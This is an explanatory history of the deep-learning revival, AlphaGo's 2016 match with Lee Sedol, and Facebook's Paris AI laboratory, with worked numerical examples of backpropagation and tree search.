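# Morgane Tual at Le Monde and the AI stories of 2015 to 2021

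## Tual's reporting and the rise of deep learning

Morgane Tual is a journalist who reported on artificial intelligence for the French daily *Le Monde* in the years before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Four AI stories stand out in France from that time: the spread of a technique called deep learning, the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, Facebook's AI laboratory in Paris, and the public argument over ethics and jobs. None of Tual's articles was available for this account, which therefore describes the events without judging her accuracy, tone or choice of sources.

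Deep learning underlies the other three stories. It is a kind of machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It uses neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units arranged in many layers. In May 2015 *Nature* published a review of the field by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three researchers who had kept working on neural networks when most of their colleagues had given up. The review is a good record of what specialists thought that year, though the three were also advocates for the field. Its main claim is that engineers no longer had to decide which features of an image or a sound to look for, because the layers could learn useful features from the data.

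### How a network learns

A single unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, called the activation, to the sum. With inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the sum is z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and the output is y = f(z). The most popular activation in 2015 was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, f(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, inputs of 1 and 0.5 with weights of 0.8 and −0.4 give a sum of 0.6, so the unit outputs 0.6. If the signs of both weights are flipped, the sum is −0.6 and the unit outputs 0.

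A single unit that sorts inputs into two classes by comparing its sum with a threshold can only divide them along a straight line (or a flat surface, when there are more than two inputs). It therefore cannot do some very easy tasks, such as "exclusive or" (XOR), which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the four possible combinations of inputs are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that should give 1 are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

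An extra layer fixes this. One unit can compute a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and another b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), where the −1 is a constant offset. An output unit that computes a − 2b then gives 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 0 when both are 1. Units between the input and the output, such as a and b, are called hidden units. LeCun and colleagues describe hidden layers as distorting the input until the last layer can separate the categories with a straight cut.

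Those XOR weights came from someone who already knew the answer. Nobody can write down the weights that pick out a dog in a photograph, so the network has to find them from labelled examples. Training starts with a measure of the error. For a single output y and a correct answer t, a common choice is E = ½(y − t)². The next step is to work out, for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight rose by a tiny amount. This quantity is the gradient, ∂E/∂w. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the error:

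w ← w − η·∂E/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

The gradient is hard to compute for weights deep inside the network, because they affect the error only through the layers after them. Backpropagation computes it with the chain rule from calculus. It starts from the error at the output and works back one layer at a time, using each layer's result to compute the result for the layer before it.

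A network with two weights is enough to show it. Say the input is x = 2, the hidden unit has weight w₁ = 0.5, the output unit has weight w₂ = 1.5, both use ReLU, and the correct answer is 1. The hidden unit outputs h = 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the output unit gives y = 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. That is too high by 0.5, for an error of 0.125. Both sums are positive, where ReLU has a slope of 1, so the backward pass needs only four multiplications and subtractions:

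- ∂E/∂y = y − t = 0.5
- ∂E/∂w₂ = 0.5 × h = 0.5
- ∂E/∂h = 0.5 × w₂ = 0.75
- ∂E/∂w₁ = 0.75 × x = 1.5

With η = 0.1, w₂ drops from 1.5 to 1.45 and w₁ from 0.5 to 0.35. The network then outputs 0.35 × 2 × 1.45 = 1.015, which is nearly right, though it converges this quickly because of the numbers chosen. With a larger step of η = 0.5, w₁ becomes −0.25, the hidden unit's sum turns negative, the output falls to 0 and the error rises to 0.5, four times its starting value. Both gradients are then zero, so further training on this example would change nothing.

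In 2015, practitioners used this procedure to train real networks with hundreds of millions of weights. They typically used stochastic gradient descent, which averages the gradients over a small batch of examples, updates the weights, and repeats with the next batch until the error stops falling. They then measured performance on a separate test set, because a network that does well only on its training examples is of little use.

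### From edges to objects

Photographs are particularly hard to classify, as LeCun and colleagues illustrate with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. Two pictures of Samoyeds in different poses and places can differ at almost every pixel, while pictures of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background can be nearly identical. A classifier has to ignore the large differences and respond to the small ones. For decades engineers designed features by hand to handle this, which took a lot of skill and had to be redone for new problems.

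A convolutional network learns the features instead, with an architecture suited to images. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights that covers one patch of the picture at a time. Take a three-by-three grid with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On an evenly lit patch, the weighted sum is 0. Where a dark area (0) on the left meets a bright one (1) on the right, the sum is 3, so this filter detects one kind of vertical edge. The network applies the same nine weights at every position to map where such edges are. Sharing weights makes sense because an edge can appear anywhere in a picture. It also greatly reduces the number of weights, since a single unit connected to every pixel of a 200 by 200 grey image would need 40,000 of its own. In a real network, backpropagation adjusts the filters along with the other weights, so nobody has to set them by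 hand.

Pooling layers sit between the filtering layers and typically keep only the largest value in each small patch of a map, so shifting an edge by a pixel makes little difference. Successive layers respond to larger and more complicated things. The first layer typically picks out edges, the second picks out motifs (particular arrangements of edges), a third may combine motifs into parts of familiar objects, and later layers respond to whole objects. For one photograph of a Samoyed, the network in the *Nature* review gave a score of 16 to "Samoyed", 5.7 to "papillon", another breed of dog, and 0.4 to "white wolf". The reviewers picked this photograph, so it illustrates the method but doesn't measure how well it works.

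The design of convolutional networks borrows from the "simple" and "complex" cells of the visual system, but the networks resemble a brain only in part. When experimenters showed the same pictures to monkeys and to a convolutional network, the network's high-level units explained half of the variance in random sets of 160 neurons from a visual area of the monkeys' brains. That is a large share for a network that nobody had fitted to monkeys.

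### An old idea and its opponents

Most of this was already old in 2015. Lepetit (2019), writing for the French computing society's bulletin, notes that commercial tools were using convolutional networks to read digits in the early 1990s, and asks why the networks took more than 20 years to spread. The delay was due partly to technical reasons and partly to a long quarrel over what artificial intelligence should be.

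*Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, describes the two sides. The logic-inspired side took reasoning to be the essence of intelligence and wanted computers to apply hand-written rules to symbols. The brain-inspired side wanted machines to learn their own representations from data. *La revanche des neurones* ("the revenge of the neurons"), by Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), gives the fullest account of the conflict between them, combining publication counts with interviews. All three researchers interviewed took part in the revival of neural networks, so the livelier anecdotes come from the brain-inspired side, which won.

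The brain-inspired approach came first. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, and in the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built on it with the perceptron, an early neural network for recognising images. The only hardware version had 400 photoelectric cells and stored its weights in adjustable resistors, which electric motors turned during training. Publicity greatly exaggerated what the machine could do. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

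Meanwhile, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others had introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956 for the rival symbolic programme. McCarthy later admitted that he invented the name partly to get away from cybernetics, the study of self-correcting machines, and to avoid having to argue with its founder, Norbert Wiener. The symbolic camp soon had most of the money. According to Cardon and colleagues, a small circle around MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research funds that the US Air Force and the defence research agency ARPA gave out between 1964 and 1974.

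In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing that a perceptron with one layer cannot compute XOR. The result covers only this simplified machine, and one hidden layer is enough to compute XOR, as the example above shows. But researchers lacked a widely understood way to train hidden layers. Funding for neural networks dried up anyway, and Rosenblatt died in 1971. Cardon and colleagues think the book did more damage than Minsky and Papert had intended.

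Symbolic AI then ran into trouble too. Its early programs worked only in simplified worlds. In the 1980s companies put their hopes in expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as rules of the form "if there is a fever, look for an infection". MYCIN, a system for diagnosing blood infections, had 600 rules. But perception and language have too many subtleties for anyone to write down. The market for expert systems collapsed, and by the early 1990s researchers had almost stopped using the term "artificial intelligence".

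Neural networks benefited from this for a while. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and a colleague made backpropagation widely known. Seppo Linnainmaa had formulated the method in 1970, Paul Werbos in 1974 and Yann LeCun in 1985, so it has no single inventor. By the late 1990s a system built around a convolutional network was reading more than 10% of all cheques in the United States. Even so, Cardon and colleagues describe 1995 to 2007 as a second exile, when neural network researchers had papers rejected and received hardly any institutional support. One interviewee recalls that only five laboratories in the world could get these networks to work.

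Their own publication counts don't fit this story well, because they show neural networks overtaking symbolic AI in the mid-1990s, just as the exile begins. A likely explanation is that the counts include any paper, in any discipline, that mentions artificial neural networks, while the rejections came from specialist conferences on machine learning and computer vision.

By then the opposition at those conferences came from within machine learning. A newer method, the support vector machine, did very well on small data sets and came with a mathematical guarantee. Its training problem was convex, which means roughly that the error forms a single bowl, so going downhill always leads to the bottom. A neural network's error has many dips, and critics objected that training could get stuck in a bad one. The worry was reasonable in theory, but LeCun and colleagues reply that in practice large networks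 nearly always reach solutions of similar quality wherever they start. In a talk during the dispute, LeCun had argued that if experiments keep working where theory offers no guarantee, the theory is inadequate.

### What changed by 2012

Experiments on small data sets could not settle the matter. Larger experiments became possible as the web supplied far more data and graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for computer graphics, let researchers train networks 10 or 20 times faster. Speech recognition benefited first. A network trained on GPUs broke a record on a standard test in 2009, and by 2012 networks developed from it were running on Android phones.

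These networks relied on a technique from around 2006 called pre-training, in which each layer first learns to reconstruct its input without labels. Pre-training did much to revive interest in the field, but researchers later found that it was necessary only for small data sets. This is decent evidence that a shortage of labelled examples had been a large part of the problem.

The turning point for images was the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep convolutional network, which LeCun and colleagues credit with "almost halving the error rates of the best competing approaches". A computer vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed in 2018 recalled error rates of 27.03%, 27.18% and 27.68% for the three best rivals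 and 17% for the new network. These are one person's memories from more than five years after the event, and the same account wrongly gives Krizhevsky's age as 17. A fall from 27% to 17% is also closer to a third than to a half, so the 17% may well be too high. The exact figures are less reliable than the overall contrast, in which the established methods finished within a percentage point of each other and the neural network beat them all by about ten.

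The same interviewee remembers someone in the packed conference room asking LeCun whether the winning model was fundamentally different from those he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun supposedly answered that they were exactly the same. That is slightly exaggerated, since in their review he, Bengio and Hinton credit the victory to efficient use of GPUs, ReLU, extra training examples made by deforming the existing pictures, and a newer technique called dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Still, the core of the method was more than 20 years old, and it took that long to succeed mostly because data and computing power had been lacking.

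Computer vision researchers quickly adopted convolutional networks, which by 2015 dominated nearly all recognition and detection tasks. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM had all started deep learning projects. Training runs that had taken weeks two years earlier now took hours. LeCun and colleagues wrote that systems combining deep learning with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward, were still "in their infancy", though they had already learned to play video games. AlphaGo used that combination to beat Lee Sedol less than a year later.

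They also expected major progress to come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning, which had long been the focus of symbolic AI researchers. AI systems now do original mathematics. In *AI posts*, Varoquaux describes one that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture, and writes that OpenAI's systems are solving one famous problem after another, sometimes using approaches that researchers recognise from their own unfinished work.

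## AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol

AlphaGo was developed by DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional and one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. The program combined deep convolutional networks with tree search, a much older technique that programs had already used to beat the best humans at chess. Programs that used search without deep learning had not come close to beating the best humans at Go.

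### Why the chess methods failed

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White gets extra points for moving second (7.5 in the Seoul match).

In theory, a program could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. If a position offers b legal moves and a game lasts d moves, there are about bᵈ lines to follow. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, gives b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, and b as about 250 and d as about 150 for Go. That gives more than 10¹²³ lines for chess and almost 10³⁶⁰ for Go.

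Go was also harder for programs than chess because nobody found a good formula for scoring a position. Size can't be the whole explanation, since both numbers are hopelessly large and programs mastered chess anyway. Chess programs look some moves ahead, stop, and score the position with a formula. Even a crude formula that counts the pieces left on each side is a decent start. In Go all stones are alike, and the fate of a group can depend on a fight that starts fifty moves later. In *Un programme de go a battu un joueur professionnel*, an explainer written shortly before the Seoul match, Cazenave and Knippel give the lack of such a formula as the reason programs stayed very weak until the 2000s, even on a small 9 by 9 board.

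Monte Carlo methods avoided the problem by evaluating positions without a formula. The program plays many partly random games, called rollouts, from the position to the end and averages the results. If White wins 60 rollouts out of 100, the position scores 0.6 for White. Monte Carlo tree search stores these results in a tree of positions and runs more of its later rollouts on moves that have done well so far. The French researcher Rémi Coulom published one of its founding papers in 2006. Programs of this kind reached professional level on the 9 by 9 board, but only matched strong amateurs on the full board. According to Cazenave and Knippel, professionals still thought it would take programs 10 or 20 years to beat them.

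### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind first trained a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability. It had 13 layers, took in the board as a 19 by 19 image, and learned from 30 million positions from games people had played on an internet server. On positions it had not seen, it predicted the human expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. The team also trained a cruder policy for rollouts, which was right only 24.2% of the time but took two microseconds per move instead of three milliseconds.

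Predicting human moves is not the same as winning, so the second stage used reinforcement learning. A copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Each game produced a result z, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and after the game the weights ρ changed according to

Δρ ∝ z · ∂log p(a|s)/∂ρ

where p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to move a in position s. After a win, every move the network had played becomes slightly more likely in similar positions, and after a loss slightly less likely. This is crude, since it rewards blunders in games that the network won anyway, but over many games good moves turn up more often on the winning side. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the network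 did not look ahead at all.

The third stage produced a value network, which takes a position and estimates who will win. DeepMind first trained it on whole human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network largely memorised the games, with an error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated new games by self-play and took 30 million positions, each from a different game. The two errors were now 0.226 and 0.234, close enough to show that the network was no longer just memorising.

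Tree search joins the pieces. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √N_total / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the probability the policy network gives the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, N_total is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The bonus u favours moves that look natural to an expert and shrinks as the search tries them more often.

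Take two candidate moves after 64 simulations, with c set to 1 for simplicity:

| Move | P | Visits | Q | u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 49 | 0.10 | 8 × 0.7 / 50 = 0.112 | 0.212 |
| B | 0.3 | 15 | 0.08 | 8 × 0.3 / 16 = 0.150 | 0.230 |

The next simulation goes through B, although A has the better average. When it reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's evaluation with the result of one fast rollout. If the value network gives −0.2 and the rollout ends in a loss, −1, the average is −0.6, which lowers B's Q to (15 × 0.08 − 0.6) / 16 = 0.0375 and its total to 0.180. A's total is now 0.213, so the search goes back to A. If the two results had been +0.2 and a win, B's total would have risen to 0.255 and the search would have tried B again. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

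The same rule can make the search overlook a good move. Suppose a third move is good but has a P of only 0.001. Before its first visit, its Q is 0 and its total is 0.008, far behind A and B. If A's average stays near 0.10, the search will run more than 10,000 simulations before it tries this move. Something like this may have decided game four in Seoul.

The policy network trained on human games worked better inside the search than the stronger self-play version. Silver and colleagues guess that this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on a single best one. Self-play therefore improved AlphaGo mainly through the value network, and the program still took its candidate moves from the network trained on human games.

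### The tests before Seoul

DeepMind ran a tournament between AlphaGo and five other Go programs, at about five seconds per move. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games. When its opponents started with four free moves, it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. DeepMind was testing its own program, but these margins leave little doubt that AlphaGo was stronger. Even with rollouts switched off and only the value network evaluating positions, AlphaGo was stronger than every other program. The version that used both won at least 95% of games against the versions that used only one.

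AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a French professional who had won the last three European championships, in London from 5 to 9 October 2015. Fan lost all five games, the first by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. DeepMind kept the result secret until the *Nature* paper came out in January 2016.

Fan was ranked 2 dan and Lee 9 dan, the highest rank, so AlphaGo's win over Fan left plenty of doubt about whether it could beat Lee in Seoul. Go experts had found mistakes in AlphaGo's play against Fan. Cazenave and Knippel reported that professionals rated the program close to the best Asian players but not yet their equal. Lee predicted that he would win by a landslide.

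### The five games

Lee played Black in game one, on 9 March. In *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*, Chouard (2016) describes watching it with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and the lead researcher David Silver. About three hours in, the DeepMind team was smiling because its engineers could see the program's estimate of the position. The public commentators didn't have that estimate, and one was still calling the game "very close" near the end. Lee resigned after three and a half hours and told reporters he was in shock.

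On move 37 of game two, on 10 March, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, further from the edge than professionals would normally consider. Commentators at first took it for a mistake. Ten years later, Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, called the move decisive because about a hundred moves afterwards the stone proved to be in exactly the right place. That may overstate the move's importance. The professional An Younggil, who analysed the game at the time, thought the lead had changed hands several times before the endgame, although Lee said he had never felt ahead.

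Some of AlphaGo's later moves in that game also looked like errors because they gave away points. AlphaGo played them because its training counted every win as +1, whatever the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty.

Lee attacked early in game three, on 12 March, and AlphaGo defended its weak stones without trouble. Lee resigned after 176 moves, which gave AlphaGo the match. Until then, some players had wondered whether the program could handle a complicated fight.

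On 13 March Lee changed his approach, taking territory along the edges and letting AlphaGo build up the centre. He then invaded the centre so that one large fight would decide the game, instead of many small gains. Commentators had begun to think he was losing when he played move 78, which IT Brew (2025) describes as a white stone wedged between two black ones. Gu Li, another top professional, said he had not seen it coming and called it a "divine move". AlphaGo replied badly. On the next move it estimated its chances of winning at 70%, but by move 87 that estimate had collapsed. AlphaGo then played a run of very poor moves and resigned after Lee played move 180.

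The Go writer David Ormerod suspected a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, which can overlook a strong line of play if it starts with a move that seems unlikely. His explanation fits the arithmetic above, though he was judging from the moves alone. The poor moves that followed are also typical of such programs. Once every option probably loses, maximising the chance of winning often means playing moves that work only if the opponent blunders.

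For game five, on 15 March, Lee asked to play Black because he thought a win with Black would be worth more. AlphaGo made what Hassabis called a "bad mistake" early and fell behind. It gradually recovered, and Lee resigned after 280 moves.

### The French reaction and what came later

Serge Abiteboul, a computer scientist at the research institute Inria, and Tristan Cazenave, a specialist in game programs at Paris-Dauphine University, responded within weeks in the French computing society's bulletin and on *Binaire*, a blog hosted by *Le Monde*. In *Go : une belle victoire... des informaticiens !* (Abiteboul and Cazenave, 2016), they called the result a victory for computer scientists and for humanity, since people had written the software and done the research behind it. They also admired Lee for winning a game alone against Google's money and processors.

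They called AlphaGo's methods very general and expected them to be used in logistics and in aligning DNA sequences. But they noted that translation software was still far below the best human translators, and that AI had many challenges left. Their example implies that a program can be the best in the world at Go and still lack most human abilities, though they didn't say outright that Go reveals little about general intelligence. This was true of AlphaGo, which could only play Go.

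Games also suit this kind of learning unusually well because the rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games against itself, and the winner is always clear. In CNRS Le Journal's *L'intelligence artificielle devient stratège*, published the year after the match, Florian Richoux of the University of Nantes says that most researchers who work on games simply find them a practical setting for tests that also attracts the media.

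AlphaGo's successors are good evidence that its methods were general, at least among board games. An improved version won 60 online games in a row against professionals around New Year 2017 and beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May. AlphaGo Zero did not need the human games that had supplied AlphaGo's candidate moves. It began with random moves, learned only from playing itself, and became what Hassabis calls arguably the strongest player in history. AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi. It mastered chess within hours and beat Stockfish, one of the best specialised chess programs.

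AlphaGo's influence is harder to trace outside games. Hassabis, who runs the company that built both systems, links it to AlphaFold 2, the 2020 system that predicts the shapes of proteins and earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. The connection looks fairly loose to an outsider, because AlphaFold learned mainly from known protein structures and had no opponent to play against. AlphaProof is much more closely related to AlphaGo. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search to prove mathematical statements in a formal language. A computer can check each step, so a valid proof gives as clear a signal as a won game. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini reached gold, with an approach that Hassabis describes as inspired by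 AlphaGo.

Translation improved in a different way, mostly through networks trained on huge amounts of text, and today's general-purpose systems grew out of the same work. Hassabis says that the latest Gemini models also use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The win over Lee was thus weak evidence that general intelligence was close, but good evidence of what learning and search could achieve on problems where a computer can check the result. Abiteboul and Cazenave were about right on both points. They did not present their translation example as a forecast of slow progress, and such a forecast would have been wrong.

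Hassabis writes that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just a new strategy for it like move 37. AI systems that prove new theorems have arguably moved closer to that standard, although people still choose most of the problems.

Lee retired in 2019, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated". In March 2026 he demonstrated a start-up's Go software at the hotel where he had played the match, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* quotes him on "an era of collaboration". That was a promotional event, and he was less upbeat in a lecture that July, when he said that AI had widened the gap between the top players and the rest because the top players make better use of it, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026).

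Five days after the report of that lecture, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, completed a 2–1 win over KataGo, one of the strongest current programs. According to 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin received a two-stone handicap and had five hours per game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Even so, people in the Go world had expected him to lose the match and thought a single win would count as a success.

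## Yann LeCun and Facebook's laboratory in Paris

AlphaGo relied on convolutional networks, the design that Yann LeCun had developed at Bell Labs in the late 1980s. By the time of the Seoul match, LeCun was running AI research at Facebook, and he had opened a Paris branch of his laboratory nine months earlier. French researchers could now work for an American technology company without leaving France. This appealed to researchers, but it meant that public institutes could lose people they might otherwise have employed.

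### From Bell Labs to Facebook

LeCun studied in Paris, at the engineering school ESIEE and the Université Pierre-et-Marie-Curie. According to the Collège de France's *Yann LeCun*, he joined Bell Labs in 1988 and became a department head at AT&T Labs in 1996. His great commercial success of those years was a cheque reader. *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (Lever, 2013) gives New York University's estimate that it was reading about 20% of American cheques by the late 1990s, which is higher than the figure in his *Nature* review. *Ces Français ont un incroyable talent* (Passebon, 2015) reports that he turned down a post as research director at Google in the early 2000s because the company was then too small for him. He began teaching at New York University in 2003.

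Facebook approached him ten years later. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had set up an AI group in September 2013 to do research "using all of the knowledge that people have shared on Facebook". LeCun recalled in Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab* that Zuckerberg offered him "carte blanche" to build the best AI laboratory in the world. He thought such a laboratory needed ambitious long-term goals, some freedom for its staff and a policy of publishing its work. Facebook announced his appointment in December 2013. He stayed in New York and kept a part-time professorship.

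The new organisation, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), hired several people LeCun had known for decades. One was Vladimir Vapnik, a former Bell Labs colleague who became a consultant in November 2014. Vapnik had helped invent the support vector machine, the old rival of neural networks.

### Why Paris

In 2013, Facebook planned to have teams in New York, California and London, but on 2 June 2015 it announced that its first AI laboratory outside the United States would be in Paris. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, said in AFP's *Facebook opens new artificial intelligence lab in Paris* (2015) that Facebook chose the city for its "concentration of talent". Gènéthique's *Artificial intelligence* (2015), citing the broadcaster BFM, reports that Facebook also considered the research tax credit, through which the French state refunds part of a company's research spending.

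Talent explains Facebook's choice of Paris fairly well, even if executives naturally prefer that explanation. Passebon describes Facebook, Twitter, Google and IBM as fighting over French specialists. In 2014, Twitter had already bought a start-up whose two founders had trained under LeCun.

AFP counted six researchers on the opening day, while Popular Science reported about five. AFP may have included the head of the laboratory, Florent Perronnin, who had already recruited five researchers, according to L'Observateur's *Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Perronnin came from Xerox's European research centre. Camille Couprie, another early recruit, had been a postdoctoral researcher with LeCun in New York and then worked at IFP Énergies nouvelles, a public energy research institute.

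Facebook had a team of six in Paris and planned to have about 12 researchers there by the end of the year. LeCun told AFP that the laboratory would be the biggest AI research facility in continental Europe.

Facebook (2015) announced that the team would do long-term research on images, language, speech and the computing systems behind them. It also had an agreement with Inria, the public institute for computer science, to work jointly with doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The company also had practical uses in mind. People were uploading more than 350 million photos to Facebook every day, and LeCun hoped that AI would help remove spam and eventually violent videos. AFP pointed out that better analysis of pictures would also create new advertising opportunities.

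LeCun taught in Paris in 2016 as a visiting professor at the Collège de France, a public institution whose lectures are free and open to anyone. *Deep learning*, the Collège de France's summary of his inaugural lecture, presents the method as a revolution that much of the scientific community at first doubted.

### What a company gains by publishing

LeCun said in 2015 that FAIR published nearly everything it did and released much of its code. Recruitment explains a lot of Facebook's willingness to share research with competitors. Scientists build their reputations on publications, and LeCun did not expect to attract the best of them to a secretive laboratory. Facebook also benefited from other people's work. Its researchers developed Torch, a software library for machine learning, with researchers at Twitter and Google's DeepMind.

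Facebook could also publish its research without giving up much of its advantage, because few others had the data and the users to exploit the results. In 2014 the company published a paper on DeepFace, a network that could tell with more than 97% accuracy whether two photos showed the same person. Facebook could use the network to tag its users' photos automatically. LeCun said an idea that worked could reach 1.5 billion people within a month.

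Another FAIR project, "Embed the World", shows how close basic research could be to the company's business. It represented photos, posts, videos and even people as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and gave related items similar vectors. Suppose a beach photo has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a post about swimming has (0.6, 0.8) and a post about taxes has (−0.6, 0.8). To compare two items, a program multiplies their first numbers, multiplies their second numbers and adds the results:

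- photo and swimming: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- photo and taxes: 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

The program can therefore match the photo with the post about swimming, although nobody has written a rule about beaches. Real vectors are much longer, and the network learns them from data. LeCun called this a way to "replace reasoning with algebra". The method could detect that two photos came from the same place, or that a text described a picture. It could also represent a person by their past likes and interests, which helps in deciding what to show them.

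FAIR's researchers also gave a neural network a memory. They fed it short statements summarising the plot of *The Lord of the Rings*, such as "Bilbo took the ring", and it could then answer questions about where the ring was at different points.

These projects belonged to FAIR as a whole. The best-known work with a large contribution from Paris was the first set of Llama language models, which Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, released in February 2023. The version with 13 billion weights did better on most tests than OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion. It had been trained on more than three times as much text. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so this mattered a great deal to university laboratories that could not afford anything the size of GPT-3.

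### The effect on French public research

In January 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron was hosting 140 heads of international companies at Versailles, Facebook promised to expand its Paris laboratory from 30 researchers to 60 and to invest €10 million by 2022. Meyer (2018), in *Facebook Is Making Big Investments in Europe in a Continent-Wide Charm Offensive*, reports that part of the money would raise the number of doctoral scholarships from 10 to 40. Facebook (2018) later gave the starting number as 15 and said it had also paid for 10 servers for public institutions. *Facebook, Google promise AI spending in Paris* (2018) mentions a team of 100 people, which probably includes the 60 researchers and 40 students.

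The students came through CIFRE, a French scheme in which a company employs the student, an academic laboratory shares the supervision, and the state pays part of the cost. Helping to train them is the best evidence that Facebook added to French research, since they could later work anywhere.

The money is less impressive. Campus France's *Choose France* describes the €10 million as three times the laboratory's current budget, but Facebook was spreading it over about five years. It was worth $12.3 million at the time, less than Facebook's revenue for eight hours even in early 2015.

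The complaint on the other side is that American companies hired people whom French taxpayers had trained. AFP reported in 2015 that Facebook would recruit from top public institutions as well as private ones, and Couprie's move from a public institute fits this. Senior scientists who leave a university usually teach less, and replacing them can take years. Google announced its own Paris research centre in the same week of 2018. It said in *Investing in France's AI Ecosystem* that Cordelia Schmid, a leading expert in computer vision, would divide her time between Inria and Google.

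LeCun had spent almost his entire career in North America, and before 2015 a French specialist who wanted a large company's data and computers often had to do the same. The laboratory gave such specialists a reason to stay in France or come back, but it also gave researchers with public jobs in France a reason to leave public science. Facebook announced how many people it was hiring but not where they had worked before, so its figures cannot show which effect was larger.

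The start-ups that came later strengthen the case for the laboratory, although they did not bring researchers back to Inria or the universities. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked on Llama in Paris, founded the language-model company Mistral AI in 2023 with Arthur Mensch, who came from DeepMind. In 2015 Passebon had noted that French expertise had not produced a "French Google". Mistral is far from that, but it is a French company competing in the same field, and two of its founders learned much of their trade on Facebook's payroll.

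### Meta changes course

The laboratory depended on Facebook's willingness to pay for long-term research. In 2022 Meta made FAIR part of Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division, although FAIR still had about 1,000 employees in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). After Llama 4 disappointed developers, Zuckerberg brought in Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. FAIR became one of its four groups, and The Verge wrote that Meta had seemed to give FAIR a lower priority for some months.

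Meta also began requiring additional review of FAIR's work before publication. Huang and Weinberg report in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that this upset the researchers. Their reaction is unsurprising, because LeCun had built the laboratory around the freedom to publish. In October 2025 Meta decided to cut around 600 jobs in its AI division, including FAIR, as Roth reported in *Meta is axing 600 roles across its AI division*.

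The following month, LeCun told Zuckerberg that he was leaving after 12 years. *Départ de Yann LeCun, frustrations de la nouvelle équipe*, in the newsletter parlonsfutur, quotes press reports that he was frustrated at not getting enough resources and that Meta no longer trusted him to keep to its message in public. The newsletter's author was seeking investors for LeCun's next company, so he had a reason to make Meta look bad, but the reports he quoted came from news organisations.

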